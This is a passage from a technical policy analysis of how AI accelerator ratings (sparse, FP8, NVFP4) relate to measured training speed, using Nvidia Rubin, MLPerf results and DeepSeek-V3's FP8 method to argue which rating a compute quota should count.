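Every generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips since the A100 supports 2:4 sparsity, and Lee and colleagues list chips from AMD and Meta that do too. Some sparse models are also openly available. For example, Red Hat (2024) published FP8 versions of Sparse-Llama, with code for running them in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models.

Qin reports that the maintainers of vLLM and of LLM Compressor, a companion tool that shrinks models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity in 2026 because few users relied on it. This is good evidence that few users of open-source software adopted it, though Nvidia's own inference software, TensorRT, has supported 2:4 weights since version 8.0.

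The only evidence that closed commercial models don't use structured sparsity is the absence of reports that they do. Companies that serve these models can write their own software and needn't disclose how they compress the weights. They can also afford the retraining that made Sparse-Llama work. vLLM's decision therefore doesn't show that nobody serves sparse models at scale.

Many people also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but in a different sense. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One large Qwen3.5 model, for example, uses about 17 billion of its nearly 400 billion parameters per token. The chip skips the other experts entirely and runs the chosen ones as ordinary dense products, which any chip can do at its dense rate. If chipmakers counted skipped experts as they count skipped weights, they could multiply a chip's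 rating by about 23 for this model.

### Rubin's adaptive sparsity

With Rubin, Nvidia began to apply sparsity to numbers that the model computes while it runs. In its January 2026 overview of the platform, Nvidia attributed the 50 PF rating to "adaptive compression". At the Hot Chips conference in August, it called the feature adaptive sparsity, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

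Nvidia explains its use in attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against each other:

1. The chip computes a score for each pair of tokens with an ordinary dense multiplication.
2. As it loads the scores from on-chip memory, it compresses them into 2:4 form and records their positions.
3. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into weights for an average.
4. A sparse multiplication uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors, and the output is dense.

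Rubin still uses the 2:4 pattern, but the chip selects which values to zero for each input, so developers don't have to prune or retrain the model. Nvidia also described the format as more general than its earlier FP4 sparsity. This probably means Rubin can keep any two numbers in each group of four, whereas Blackwell has to keep or drop numbers in pairs. Eight numbers would then have 36 possible arrangements, compared with 6 on Blackwell.

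Doing the compression in hardware removes a serious obstacle. When Qin pruned attention weights in software on an H100, the sparse 16-bit multiplication ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the dense one, but the whole operation, including selecting and compressing the numbers, ran at about 40% of dense speed.

Attention also seems to tolerate this pruning well. Qin found that keeping two of every four attention scores in a Llama-3.1-8B model raised perplexity only from 7.23 to 7.29. Pruning the inputs to the model's linear layers raised it to about 14, and pruning those layers' weights raised it to about 21.

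These results cast doubt on Nvidia's broader claim. ServeTheHome reports that adaptive sparsity also covers the linear layers around attention and the feed-forward layers, that users turn it on with a flag, and that most models need no fine-tuning. As evidence, Nvidia presented two nearly identical images and benchmarks on which a large Qwen3.5 model scored about the same with and without sparsity. ServeTheHome called the image comparison a single handpicked data point. Larger models may tolerate pruning better than the 8-billion-parameter model that Qin tested, and Nvidia's method may differ from Qin's, but only Nvidia has reported results for the linear layers on Rubin.

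### Why 50 and not 70

Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 PF, although twice its dense rate would be 70 PF. Neither Nvidia's technical posts nor the Hot Chips report explains the difference, but two explanations fit the numbers.

The chip may be unable to deliver data to its tensor cores fast enough in sparse mode, when they work through the dense matrix faster and need more of its numbers per clock tick. If Rubin skips half of the operations in its 50 PF rating, it carries out only 25 PF of arithmetic, which is less than in dense mode, so some of its multipliers must be idle. The B300 has a similar gap, with a sparse FP4 rate only a third above its dense rate.

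Alternatively, 50 PF may be an average over a mix of work. If a share *f* of the operations runs at twice the dense rate and the rest at the dense rate, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − *f*/2), so a speed-up of 50/35 requires *f* = 0.6. Nvidia's statement that softmax and the second attention product run about twice as fast fits this explanation better, but doesn't prove it.

Nvidia rates training at the dense 35 PF. It offers the feature as an option in inference software, where an approximate answer may be good enough. In training, errors from dropped values would also enter the gradients. However, one Hot Chips slide linked structured sparsity to both training and inference, so a sparse training mode may follow.

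The speed of a 2:4 multiplication doesn't depend on the data, because the chip keeps two numbers out of every four whatever their values. The model loses little accuracy if the two dropped numbers are close to zero, but a substantial amount if all four are large. It is unclear whether Rubin can detect groups of four large numbers and process them densely. If it can, its speed would depend on the data.

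The gain for a whole model depends on the workload. Attention takes up a larger share of the arithmetic as prompts get longer, so a service that handles very long documents would benefit more than one that answers short questions.

### Would a dense-only rule exclude it?

A rule that counts only dense operations, as the US TPP measure does, would rate Rubin at 35 PF in NVFP4, but only if it defines "dense" by the multiplications the chip carries out. Nvidia's January overview listed 50 PF as the "NVFP4 inference" rate without calling it sparse, so a regulator who relied on that label could easily count it as dense. A version of Nvidia's later post on Rubin's architecture describes the 50 PF as sparse.

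The case for excluding the extra 15 PF is that it represents no additional arithmetic. Ordinary dense training can't use it, and so far the evidence that it is useful across whole models comes from Nvidia's own tests. A dense rate is also easier to verify, because an inspector can measure it without deciding how much accuracy a model may lose.

The case for including it is that Rubin removes the main reason customers ignored sparsity. If they can turn sparsity on with a flag and keep their accuracy, a dense-only rule could understate the chip's inference capacity by up to 30%. The rule would also encourage chipmakers to devote chip area to sparse modes that don't count towards the quota.

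However, counting every chip at its sparse rate would allow more Rubins than counting dense rates. Suppose a quota allows one million B200s or their equivalent in FP4. The industry could make about 257,000 Rubins instead under dense rates and 360,000 under sparse rates, because sparsity doubles the B200's rating but raises Rubin's by only 43%. The B200's doubled rating depends on the pairs pattern, which Qin couldn't make accurate even after retraining on a billion tokens. Dense rates are therefore the better basis for now. If independent tests confirm Nvidia's accuracy claims, regulators could add a separate allowance for adaptive sparsity, based on the speed-up measured in those tests.

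## Measured speed in 16, 8 and 4 bits

A chip can run matrix multiplications alone at close to its dense rating in any format, but whole training runs fall well short of that rating. The shortfall seems to grow as the format uses fewer bits.

### Matrix products alone

*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) measured how fast a B200's tensor cores can run when a stream of independent multiplications keeps them busy.

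| Format | Measured speed | Share of the authors' computed peak | Share of Nvidia's dense rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.93 PF | 96% | 86% |
| FP8 | 3.85 PF | 96% | 86% |
| FP4 | 7.70 PF | 96% | 86% |

The two shares differ because the authors calculated the peak themselves, from the number of cores, the operations per clock tick and the clock speed. Their result for BF16 is about 2 PF, while Nvidia's rating is 2.25 PF. If both count the same circuits, Nvidia assumes a clock speed about 12% higher.

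On these figures, the share doesn't fall as bit width falls, but the study has problems. It reports 1.51 PF in BF16 for the H200, above the H100's dense peak of 0.99 PF, although *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) describes the two Hopper chips as very similar except in their memory. The main table gives no matrix sizes. A second table, for a single instruction that multiplies a 64 × 16 tile by a 16 × 8 tile, puts the B200 at 0.48 PF in BF16 and 3.85 PF in FP4, a ratio of 8 instead of 4. At best, the study shows that tensor cores can run near their rating when the data are already next to them.

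Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, timed full-sized matrix products, for which the numbers must be read from the chip's main memory. They multiplied square matrices with 8,192 to 32,768 rows on a B200, a B300 and an RTX PRO 6000, as part of a method for emulating FP64. The chips reached at least half of their rated peak in INT8, FP8 and FP4, except that the B300 reached less than a third in FP4. A different Nvidia software library raised the B300's FP4 share to 48% for 8,192 rows and 52% for 16,384. They didn't test BF16, so these results can't show whether the share of peak falls all the way from 16 bits to 4.

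Utilisation also depends on which peak the tester divides by. Mazumder and colleagues derived the B300's FP4 peak from a whole-rack figure. If that was the GB300 rack, with 15 PF per chip, then 52% utilisation is 7.8 PF. The same speed is 58% of the 13.5 PF that Nvidia gives for the B300 on its eight-chip board, and 78% of the 10 PF listed in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026).

### Why chips fall short of their ratings

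When all its arithmetic units are busy, a chip may reach its power limit and lower its clock below the speed used to calculate its rating. The GB300 trains models faster than the GB200, although both have the same BF16 and FP8 ratings. Nvidia attributes the difference to the GB300's larger power budget and to its larger memory, which lets developers split a model across fewer chips and so reduces the time spent on communication between chips.

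Memory traffic becomes a bigger obstacle as formats get narrower, partly because the results of a multiplication stay wide even when the inputs shrink. Suppose a Rubin chip multiplies two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices and writes the result in 16 bits:

| | Arithmetic at the dense rating | Moving inputs and result |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.3 microseconds | 1.3 microseconds |
| NVFP4 | 0.49 microseconds | 0.68 microseconds |

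In BF16, the chip can move data while it computes and still finish in 4.3 microseconds. In NVFP4, it has to wait for its memory, so the product takes at least 0.68 microseconds. The speed-up is at most 6.3 times, not the 8.75 times that the ratings suggest. With 8,192 rows, the arithmetic takes longer than the data movement in both formats, because arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix size and traffic with its square. Benchmarks on large matrices therefore flatter narrow formats. (This calculation ignores data that the chip keeps in its on-chip memory between operations.)

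Converting numbers to a narrow format also takes time, because the scaling and rounding of each block don't run on the tensor cores' multipliers. In Mazumder and colleagues' FP64 emulation, the time for conversion and the other supporting steps grows with the square of the matrix size. The multiplications took only 49% to 56% of the total time on the B200 for matrices with 8,192 rows, but at least three quarters for 32,768 rows on every chip profiled at that size. Emulating FP64 requires more conversion than ordinary training, so the overhead in training should be smaller.

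Much of a training step doesn't use 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. Softmax, normalisation and the routers in mixture-of-experts models usually run in 16 or 32 bits, and developers keep some matrix products at higher precision to protect accuracy. According to Nvidia, training runs for mixture-of-experts models computed attention in 16 bits until recently. Nvidia's router code used FP64 until engineers switched it to FP32 and combined several of its steps.

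### The effect on a whole training step

Suppose that matrix multiplication takes up 70% of a training step's time and that a narrower format doubles its speed. If the original step took 100 milliseconds, the multiplications now take 35 instead of 70, and the other work still takes 30. The new step takes 65 milliseconds, so it runs 100/65 = 1.54 times as fast. In general, if a share *m* of the time is matrix multiplication and that part runs *s* times as fast:

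speed-up of the whole step = 1 / (1 − *m* + *m*/*s*)

A second halving of the bit width helps less. If the multiplications speed up by another factor of 2, they take 17.5 milliseconds and the whole step takes 47.5 milliseconds. That is 1.37 times as fast as after the first halving and 2.1 times as fast as the original, although the chip's peak has quadrupled. Even infinitely fast multiplication would make the step only 3.3 times as fast as the original. Utilisation would fall to 77% of its original level after the first halving and to 53% after the second, even if every matrix product ran at the same share of its peak in all three formats.

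The cloud company Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports that eight B200s trained Llama 3.1 8B to a target accuracy in 99.21 minutes in FP8 and 86.22 minutes in FP4. (Its table appears to swap the two columns, since the text describes FP4 as faster.) FP4 cut the time by 13%, making training 1.15 times as fast, although the B200's FP4 rating is twice its FP8 rating. By the formula above, this is the gain expected if only 26% of the original time had benefited from the doubling.

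Lambda averaged ten trials but did not submit the FP4 result to MLPerf. It describes the model as limited by memory bandwidth, and larger models, with larger matrices, may gain more from FP4. The test is still the cleanest evidence here that utilisation falls as bit width falls, since the FP4 run's utilisation of peak was only 58% of the FP8 run's.

### Timed training runs

MLPerf Training is the standard public benchmark for training speed. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, sets a target accuracy for each model, and companies submit the time their systems take to reach it. If a number format slowed down learning, the result would include the extra time, which a test of matrix multiplication alone would miss. MLCommons (2026) describes the tests as peer-reviewed and says they cover models, software and hardware together.

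The table compares runs with equal numbers of chips. The last three columns show how much the dense rating rose from the older chip to the newer one.

| Model | Older and newer chip | Chips per run | Minutes | Gain per chip | BF16 rating | FP8 rating | FP4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Hopper, GB200 | 512 | 269.12, 121.09 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300, Rubin | 1,024 | 8.03, 4.14 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
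| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200, Rubin | 256 | about 48, 17.65 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GB200, Rubin | 72 | 13.70, 7.16 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The first row comes from Nvidia's account of the v5.0 round in 2025. The second comes from Nvidia (2026) and the last two from the cloud provider CoreWeave, all for the v6.1 round in November 2026. DeepSeek-V3 is an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters.

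From Hopper to the GB200, the gain in measured speed was 88% of the gain in rating. Nobody had yet submitted a 4-bit run, and the BF16 and FP8 ratings rose by the same factor, so the comparison gives the same result with either format.

The next round, v5.1, included the first FP4 submissions. Nvidia reported that GB300s trained Llama 3.1 405B more than 4 times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips. That speedup is a little over half the 7.6-fold increase in dense rating from the H100's FP8 to the GB300's FP4, but well above the 2.5-fold increase in the BF16 rating.

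Rubin's results are harder to match to a format because Nvidia's results table doesn't list the precision of each run. Across seven tests, Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300. Its BF16 rating is 1.6 times the GB300's, which is within that range, while its FP8 and FP4 ratings rose by more than the range. If both DeepSeek-V3 runs did most of their arithmetic in FP8, the fraction of its FP8 peak that Rubin reached was only about 55% of the fraction the GB300 reached. But CoreWeave's gain of 2.7 times over the GB200 is far above the BF16 figure. A quota that counted only BF16 operations would undercount that gain, and one that counted FP8 would overcount it.

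Dense FP8 ratings matched measured speed more closely in a comparison across companies. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists DeepSeek-V3 runs that took 1.53 minutes on 8,192 GB300s and 1.70 minutes on 8,192 of Google's Ironwood chips. The GB300 was 11% faster, and its dense FP8 rating is about 8% higher than Ironwood's 4.6 PF. Dividing the GB300's FP4 rating by Ironwood's FP8 rating would have predicted that the GB300 was more than 3 times as fast.

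Few submitters publish a run's speed in FLOP/s. For Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia reports up to 1.96 PF per GB200, or 39% of the dense FP8 rating. For DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia reported 1.65 PF per GB300 in June 2026, or 33% of the FP8 rating and 11% of the FP4 rating. The FP8 shares are not far below the 50% that Scher and colleagues assume.

### Software changes between rounds

The GB300's 1.65 PF on DeepSeek-V3 was 27% higher than the 1.30 PF Nvidia had reached three months earlier on the same chip. The whole gain came from software and was larger than the 15% Lambda gained by switching from FP8 to FP4. Hardwareluxx puts software gains since the previous round at about 20% for AMD and 20% to 85% for Nvidia, depending on the model.

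Few of the improvements Nvidia lists concern number formats. Combining small operations and removing the host processor from the training loop gave gains of more than 8% on DeepSeek-V3 and 93% on gpt-oss-20b. Overlapping communication with computation added 8%, and dividing work more evenly between groups of chips saved 4%. Two changes lowered the precision of the arithmetic by moving attention and the model's final projection to MXFP8, but both arrived in the same round as the other improvements.

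The published times for the first FP4 record also don't show how much of the speedup came from FP4. In v5.1, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell chips, 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell result of the previous round. Its run on 2,560 chips took 18.79 minutes, so doubling the chips accounts for a factor of 1.9. Nvidia credits the remaining factor of about 1.4 to NVFP4 and general software improvements together.

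Comparing chips within one round removes some of this confusion, but software for new chips has had less time to be optimized. After submitting its Rubin results, Nvidia repeated three of the tests with newer software and got shorter times, though MLCommons has not verified them. The gap between Rubin and the GB300 may therefore widen.

### Benchmarks as a basis for rating chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues' quota proposal allows for training benchmarks, which measure what peak ratings leave out, including memory, networking and whether a format preserves accuracy. An FP4 mode that developers couldn't use would also not raise a chip's score on these benchmarks.

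However, a benchmark result depends on the whole system and how well engineers tuned it, not just on the chip. In v6.1, 256 Rubins trained DeepSeek-V3 in 16.12 minutes in the best result that Hardwareluxx lists, but took 17.65 minutes at CoreWeave, 9% longer. Cluster size also matters. Ten times as many GB300s (10,240 instead of 1,024) finished only 5.8 times as fast, so each chip in the larger cluster would get a 42% lower weight.

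The tests are also short. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* notes that production training runs can last weeks or months, whereas the record for DeepSeek-V3 in that round was about two minutes. For the gpt-oss-20b test, MLCommons chose a "representative sliver" of training to reduce costs. Such short runs reveal little about the breakdowns that a long run has to withstand.

Chipmakers now tune their submissions to make their chips look fast, because they want to sell them. If a high score used up more of a maker's quota, the maker would prefer a low one, and could submit poorly tuned software or nothing at all. AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-V3 in v6.1, for example, so a regulator using that test would have had no score for AMD's chips. A regulator could run the tests itself, but would need engineers as skilled as the maker's to get the same speed.

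Software also keeps improving after a chip is made. If a regulator had weighted one million GB300s by their speed on DeepSeek-V3, three months of software work would have added as much capacity as another 270,000 chips, without using any quota. A peak rating doesn't change with software. Training benchmarks would be more useful for choosing between formats. If chips repeatedly gain much less in training than their FP4 ratings imply, the regulator has a reason to give FP4 less weight.

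## DeepSeek-V3 and training in 8 bits

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, provided the first public evidence that 8-bit arithmetic works throughout the full training of a very large model. It trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in FP8 and described its method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training.

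DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, with slower links between chips and lower FP64 speed. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later training stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, not counting earlier research and trial runs.

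### What ran in FP8

DeepSeek ran all three matrix products of each linear layer (one for the output and two for the gradients) in FP8. It kept steps that are more sensitive to low precision, and some that take little compute, at higher precision.

| Part of the training run | Format |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the linear layers' matrix products | FP8 |
| Results of those products | BF16 or FP32 |
| Attention, normalisation, embedding, output layer, expert routers | BF16 or FP32 |
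| Master copy of the weights, accumulated gradients | FP32 |
| Running averages that guide the weight updates | BF16 |
| Activations saved for computing gradients | mostly FP8, some in a custom 12-bit format |
| Activations sent to experts on other chips | FP8 on the way out, BF16 on the way back |

The weights need a wide master copy because each training step changes them only slightly. Between 1 and 2, E4M3 has steps of 1/8, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 would leave it at 1, no matter how many times the addition was repeated. The FP32 copy accumulates these small changes, and the software makes FP8 versions of the weights for the matrix products.

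Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token. Of these, 222 billion, or 89%, come from three matrix products that each use two operations for each of the 37 billion active parameters. The share done in FP8 was slightly lower than 89%, because the 222 billion include the output layer and the routers, which ran at higher precision.

### Scale factors for tiles and blocks

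DeepSeek divided activations into tiles of 128 numbers, all from one token, and weights into 128-by-128 blocks. Each tile or block has its own scale factor, which maps its largest value to 448, the top of the E4M3 range.

Giving each small group of values its own scale limits the damage from outliers. Suppose one activation in a tensor is 448 and another is 0.0009. With a single scale for the whole tensor, the scale is 1, and 0.0009 rounds to zero because the smallest positive E4M3 value is about 0.002. If 0.0009 is instead scaled within a tile whose largest value is 0.448, the scale is 0.001. Dividing by the scale gives 0.9, which rounds to 0.875 and comes back as 0.000875, an error of about 3%.

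The shape of the groups matters too. In a test on a model with about 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek also used 128-by-128 blocks for the activation gradients, and training diverged. The company suspects that some tokens have much larger gradients than others, so tokens in the same block can't share a scale.

DeepSeek used E4M3 even for gradients, because numbers in a small group need less range. Micikevicius and colleagues had recommended E5M2 for gradients. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) later also recommended E4M3 even for gradients when using Blackwell chips' 8-bit MX format, which has one scale for every 32 numbers.

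### Sums with 14 binary digits

DeepSeek found that the H800's tensor cores add up FP8 products less precisely than DeepSeek's engineers needed. The chip takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest, and cuts off everything beyond about 14 binary digits. It also keeps the running total to 14 digits, compared with 24 in FP32.

With 14 binary digits, a running total of 1,000 can change only in steps of 1/16, compared with 1/16,384 in FP32. If the next number to be added is 0.05, the chip drops it. These losses build up in long sums. In a test on random matrices, where each result was the sum of 4,096 products, DeepSeek measured errors of up to nearly 2%.

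DeepSeek worked around the problem in software:

1. The tensor cores add up 128 products at their limited precision.
2. The software copies the partial sum to the chip's CUDA cores, its general-purpose arithmetic units.
3. The CUDA cores multiply the partial sum by the scale factors and add it to a total in FP32.
4. Meanwhile, another group of threads keeps the tensor cores busy with the next multiplications.

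According to DeepSeek, 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without slowing training much. The extra arithmetic is small, since the CUDA cores perform only a few operations for every 256 on the tensor cores. But DeepSeek says in its technical report that moving the partial sums back and forth still reduces efficiency.

Other evidence supports the 14-digit figure. Zhao and colleagues describe a 22-bit register with 13 bits after the point, or 14 digits counting the implied leading 1. Mazumder and colleagues cite a separate study that also found 13 bits after the point, and the precision of these sums on Hopper is between FP16 and FP32, according to Nvidia's documentation. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) tested eleven of Nvidia's chips for *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* and say such documentation is rare. They note that the V100, from 2017, sums FP16 products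 with all 23 of FP32's bits after the point.

Blackwell seems to have fixed the problem. Its tensor cores apply the scale factors themselves. When Mazumder and colleagues tested a B200's FP8 sums up to the limit of FP32, the results were exact. They didn't test a B300, and Nvidia's documentation for the two chips doesn't specify the precision of the sums.

### What a rating leaves out

An FP8 rating counts additions regardless of their precision. The B200's rating is 2.3 times the H100's in both BF16 and FP8, but FP8 training on the H100 needs a workaround that the B200 doesn't. The FP8 ratings therefore probably understate the B200's advantage in 8-bit training.

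The H800 also had to convert numbers to FP8 before multiplying them. It read each 16-bit activation from memory, wrote it back in 8 bits and then read it again, which moved four bytes per number instead of the two that a BF16 multiplication needs. DeepSeek asked chipmakers to combine the conversion with the transfer into on-chip memory.

Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran write that, on Blackwell, work needing high precision runs at half the speed of work that keeps its sums in FP16. If this applies to FP8 multiplication, a chip could have two FP8 ratings, and a quota would have to specify the width of the sum.

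A quota should count FP8 operations by the width of their inputs, whatever the precision of the sums. If it counted them only when the chip sums them in FP32, the H800 would count at its BF16 rating, half its FP8 rating, although DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter model with the chip's FP8 units. Chipmakers could also narrow the sums on purpose, which saves silicon, and leave customers to restore the precision in software.

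### Delivered speed

Zhao and colleagues report that each H800 delivered 0.385 PF during training, or 0.432 PF counting the half of the attention calculation that a language model discards. The chip-hours are consistent with the lower figure, since 250 billion operations for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, divided by 2.664 million chip-hours, gives 0.386 PF.

Zhao and colleagues calculated utilisation from the BF16 rating, which gives 39%, although most of the arithmetic ran in FP8. Measured against the FP8 rating, utilisation was 19%. Neither rating exactly matches the mix of formats. If 89% of the operations ran at the FP8 peak and the rest at the BF16 peak, the chip's upper limit would be about 1.8 PF, a tenth below its FP8 rating.

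DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for moving data between chips, which left the tensor cores in those blocks idle.

FP8 can still speed up training when the delivered speed is below the BF16 rating, because BF16 training also falls short of its peak. DeepSeek claims only a theoretical doubling of speed over BF16. *MOSS* (2025) measured a 34% gain in training speed over BF16 when using its FP8 method on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

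### Validation against BF16

Before the main run, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and trained on about 0.9 trillion. For each model, the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats, which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

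The larger test used a model with a third as many parameters as the final one, trained on 6% as many tokens. DeepSeek did not also train the full model in BF16, which would have roughly doubled the cost, so its quality in BF16 is unknown. The company reports that the full run was stable, with no loss spikes it couldn't recover from and no need to return to an earlier checkpoint. The finished model also outperformed the other open models DeepSeek compared it with on most benchmarks. These results show that FP8 is good enough to train a leading open model, but they don't rule out some loss of accuracy compared with BF16.

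Later comparisons also found a small penalty or none. In *MOSS*, the loss curves for FP8 and BF16 were nearly identical. *Puro-2B* (2026), which uses DeepSeek's tile and block sizes, reports that FP8 raised the loss by 0.0031 to 0.0039 at each of five model sizes. If the loss was between 2 and 3, that is an increase of 0.1% to 0.2%. The increase is probably not noise, since it appeared at all five sizes.

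A revised version of *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money, DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level software for DeepSeek-V3. It also warns that a new method may work only on the model designs and settings its developers tuned it for.

### Who has trained in FP8 since

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia's 2025 report, says that FP8 training is "now widely adopted". It cites three works for FP8's popularity: the format proposal by Micikevicius and colleagues, the DeepSeek-V3 report and *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*. Of these, only the DeepSeek-V3 report documents how a company trained its flagship model.

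Other developers have used FP8 too. DeepL, a translation company, says it used FP8 to train and run its language models after installing a cluster of 544 H100s. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in FP8, following DeepSeek's method, as the baseline for its 4-bit experiments. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* mentions reports that Meta trained Llama 4 and Cohere trained Command A in FP8. Both models were released in 2025. This evidence is second-hand, and the institute was writing before Llama 4 came out.

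DeepSeek probably continued with FP8 after V3, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training framework built on V3's. But "trained in FP8" never covers the whole run. V4's optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) performs some of its matrix multiplications in BF16.

The evidence for continued BF16 training is less direct. If Zhao and colleagues are right that DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model trained in FP8, Llama 3.1 405B and other open models from earlier in 2024 used wider formats. Two papers on FP8 training from November 2025 still treat BF16 as the norm, with *FP8-Flow-MoE* calling it "mainstream" and *MOSS* describing it as the "widely adopted" baseline. Both papers promote FP8 methods, which is some reason to present BF16 as the standard to beat. Nvidia similarly had a reason to present FP8 as established before moving on to 4 bits.

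The broadest survey is *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI. The institute used a language model to search technical reports and code for the training formats of 837 notable AI models released since 2008. It found that FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. In May 2025, it described FP8 training as "now emerging" and projected that it could become standard by around 2028.

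However, Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of the 837 models, about a third. Many recent high-profile models are missing because their developers disclosed too little about training. Some of these could have used FP8 early, since Epoch AI also found that the early models to use a new format tended to be among those trained with the most computation.

Nvidia's claim is plausible but unproven. Several companies had trained sizeable models in FP8 by the end of 2025, but public sources don't show that most developers had done so, and they reveal very little about closed laboratories.

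### The rating that fits each period

Until late 2024, the dense BF16 rating best described how large models were trained, at least where developers disclosed the format. With DeepSeek-V3, the dense FP8 rating became the better description for some leading models, and in 2025 developers used both formats.

The choice between BF16 and FP8 ratings hardly mattered for a quota at that time, because the H100, B200 and B300 are all rated twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. The main exception was the A100, which has no FP8 mode. An H100 counts as 3.2 A100s if a regulator compares BF16 ratings, but as 6.3 if it compares the H100's FP8 rating with the A100's BF16 rating.

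In 2026, dense FP8 is the best-supported single rating for large training runs, although Nvidia has pretrained its *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) in the 4-bit format NVFP4. The choice of format matters more now because of Rubin, which counts as 1.8 B200s in BF16 and 3.9 in FP8. To find out which figure is closer to actual practice, a regulator could require developers to report the formats they train in.

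## Nvidia's trials of training in 4 bits

Rubin's dense NVFP4 rating is twice its FP8 rating, but the difference matters for training only if developers can train good models with 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia published the first long test, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, in September 2025. The company trained two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens each, one mostly in NVFP4 and the other mostly in FP8 with DeepSeek's method. The model is a hybrid of the usual transformer design and Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, so the model needs few attention layers.

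For the first 80% of training, the NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% in the last 20%, when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) gradually decreased. The two models' test scores stayed closer than their losses.

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
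| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The NVFP4 model did worse on both coding tests, which Nvidia suspects is noise. Later evidence makes that plausible. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained two other models three times each with Nvidia's recipe. Coding scores varied between identical runs by about 6% on average, and the NVFP4 model's coding average was 4.8% below the FP8 model's. But MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6% to 10%, so the near-tie on that test is partly luck. (Agrusa and colleagues used only a tenth as many tokens, and scores may vary less after longer training.)

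### The four parts of the recipe

When Nvidia put every linear layer in NVFP4 without further precautions, its models diverged early in training, meaning the loss rose and did not recover. The recipe adds four precautions.

The first is to keep the most sensitive layers in BF16. The 12-billion-parameter model has 62 modules with two linear layers each. Nvidia kept the first two modules and the last eight in BF16, which is 16% of the linear layers, and it recommends about 15% in general. Keeping the last layers in BF16 matters most. In tests on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, training was stable with the last four modules in BF16 but not with the first four. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason, which is that unusually large values, or outliers, tend to build up in the deepest layers. As in DeepSeek's FP8 method, attention,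 the embedding, the output layer and the master copy of the weights also stay at higher precision.

The second precaution deals with outliers, which make the smaller numbers in their block round to zero. Nvidia applies a random Hadamard transform, which replaces each number in a group with a sum of all of them, some with their signs flipped. In a group of four, the transform turns 6, 1, −1 and 0 into 3, 2, 4 and 3. The largest value falls from 6 to 4, and none is near zero any more. If the software transforms both matrices in a product, the two transforms cancel:

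(A × H) × (Hᵀ × B) = A × B

Nvidia uses groups of 16 and transforms only the inputs to the product that computes the weight gradients. Transforming the inputs to the other two products made the small model worse.

The third precaution, two-dimensional scaling, keeps each weight at the same value throughout a training step. As with 2:4 sparsity, the numbers in a block must lie along the dimension that the chip sums over. That dimension differs between the output and gradient calculations, so each weight belongs to two different blocks. A weight of 0.98 becomes 0.80 in a block whose largest value is 1.2, but 1.00 in a block whose largest value is 1.5. The chip would then calculate gradients for a slightly different network from the one that produced the output. Nvidia avoids this by giving each 16-by-16 square of weights one scale, which is the same in both directions. This makes the scaling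 coarser, because 256 numbers share a scale instead of 16.

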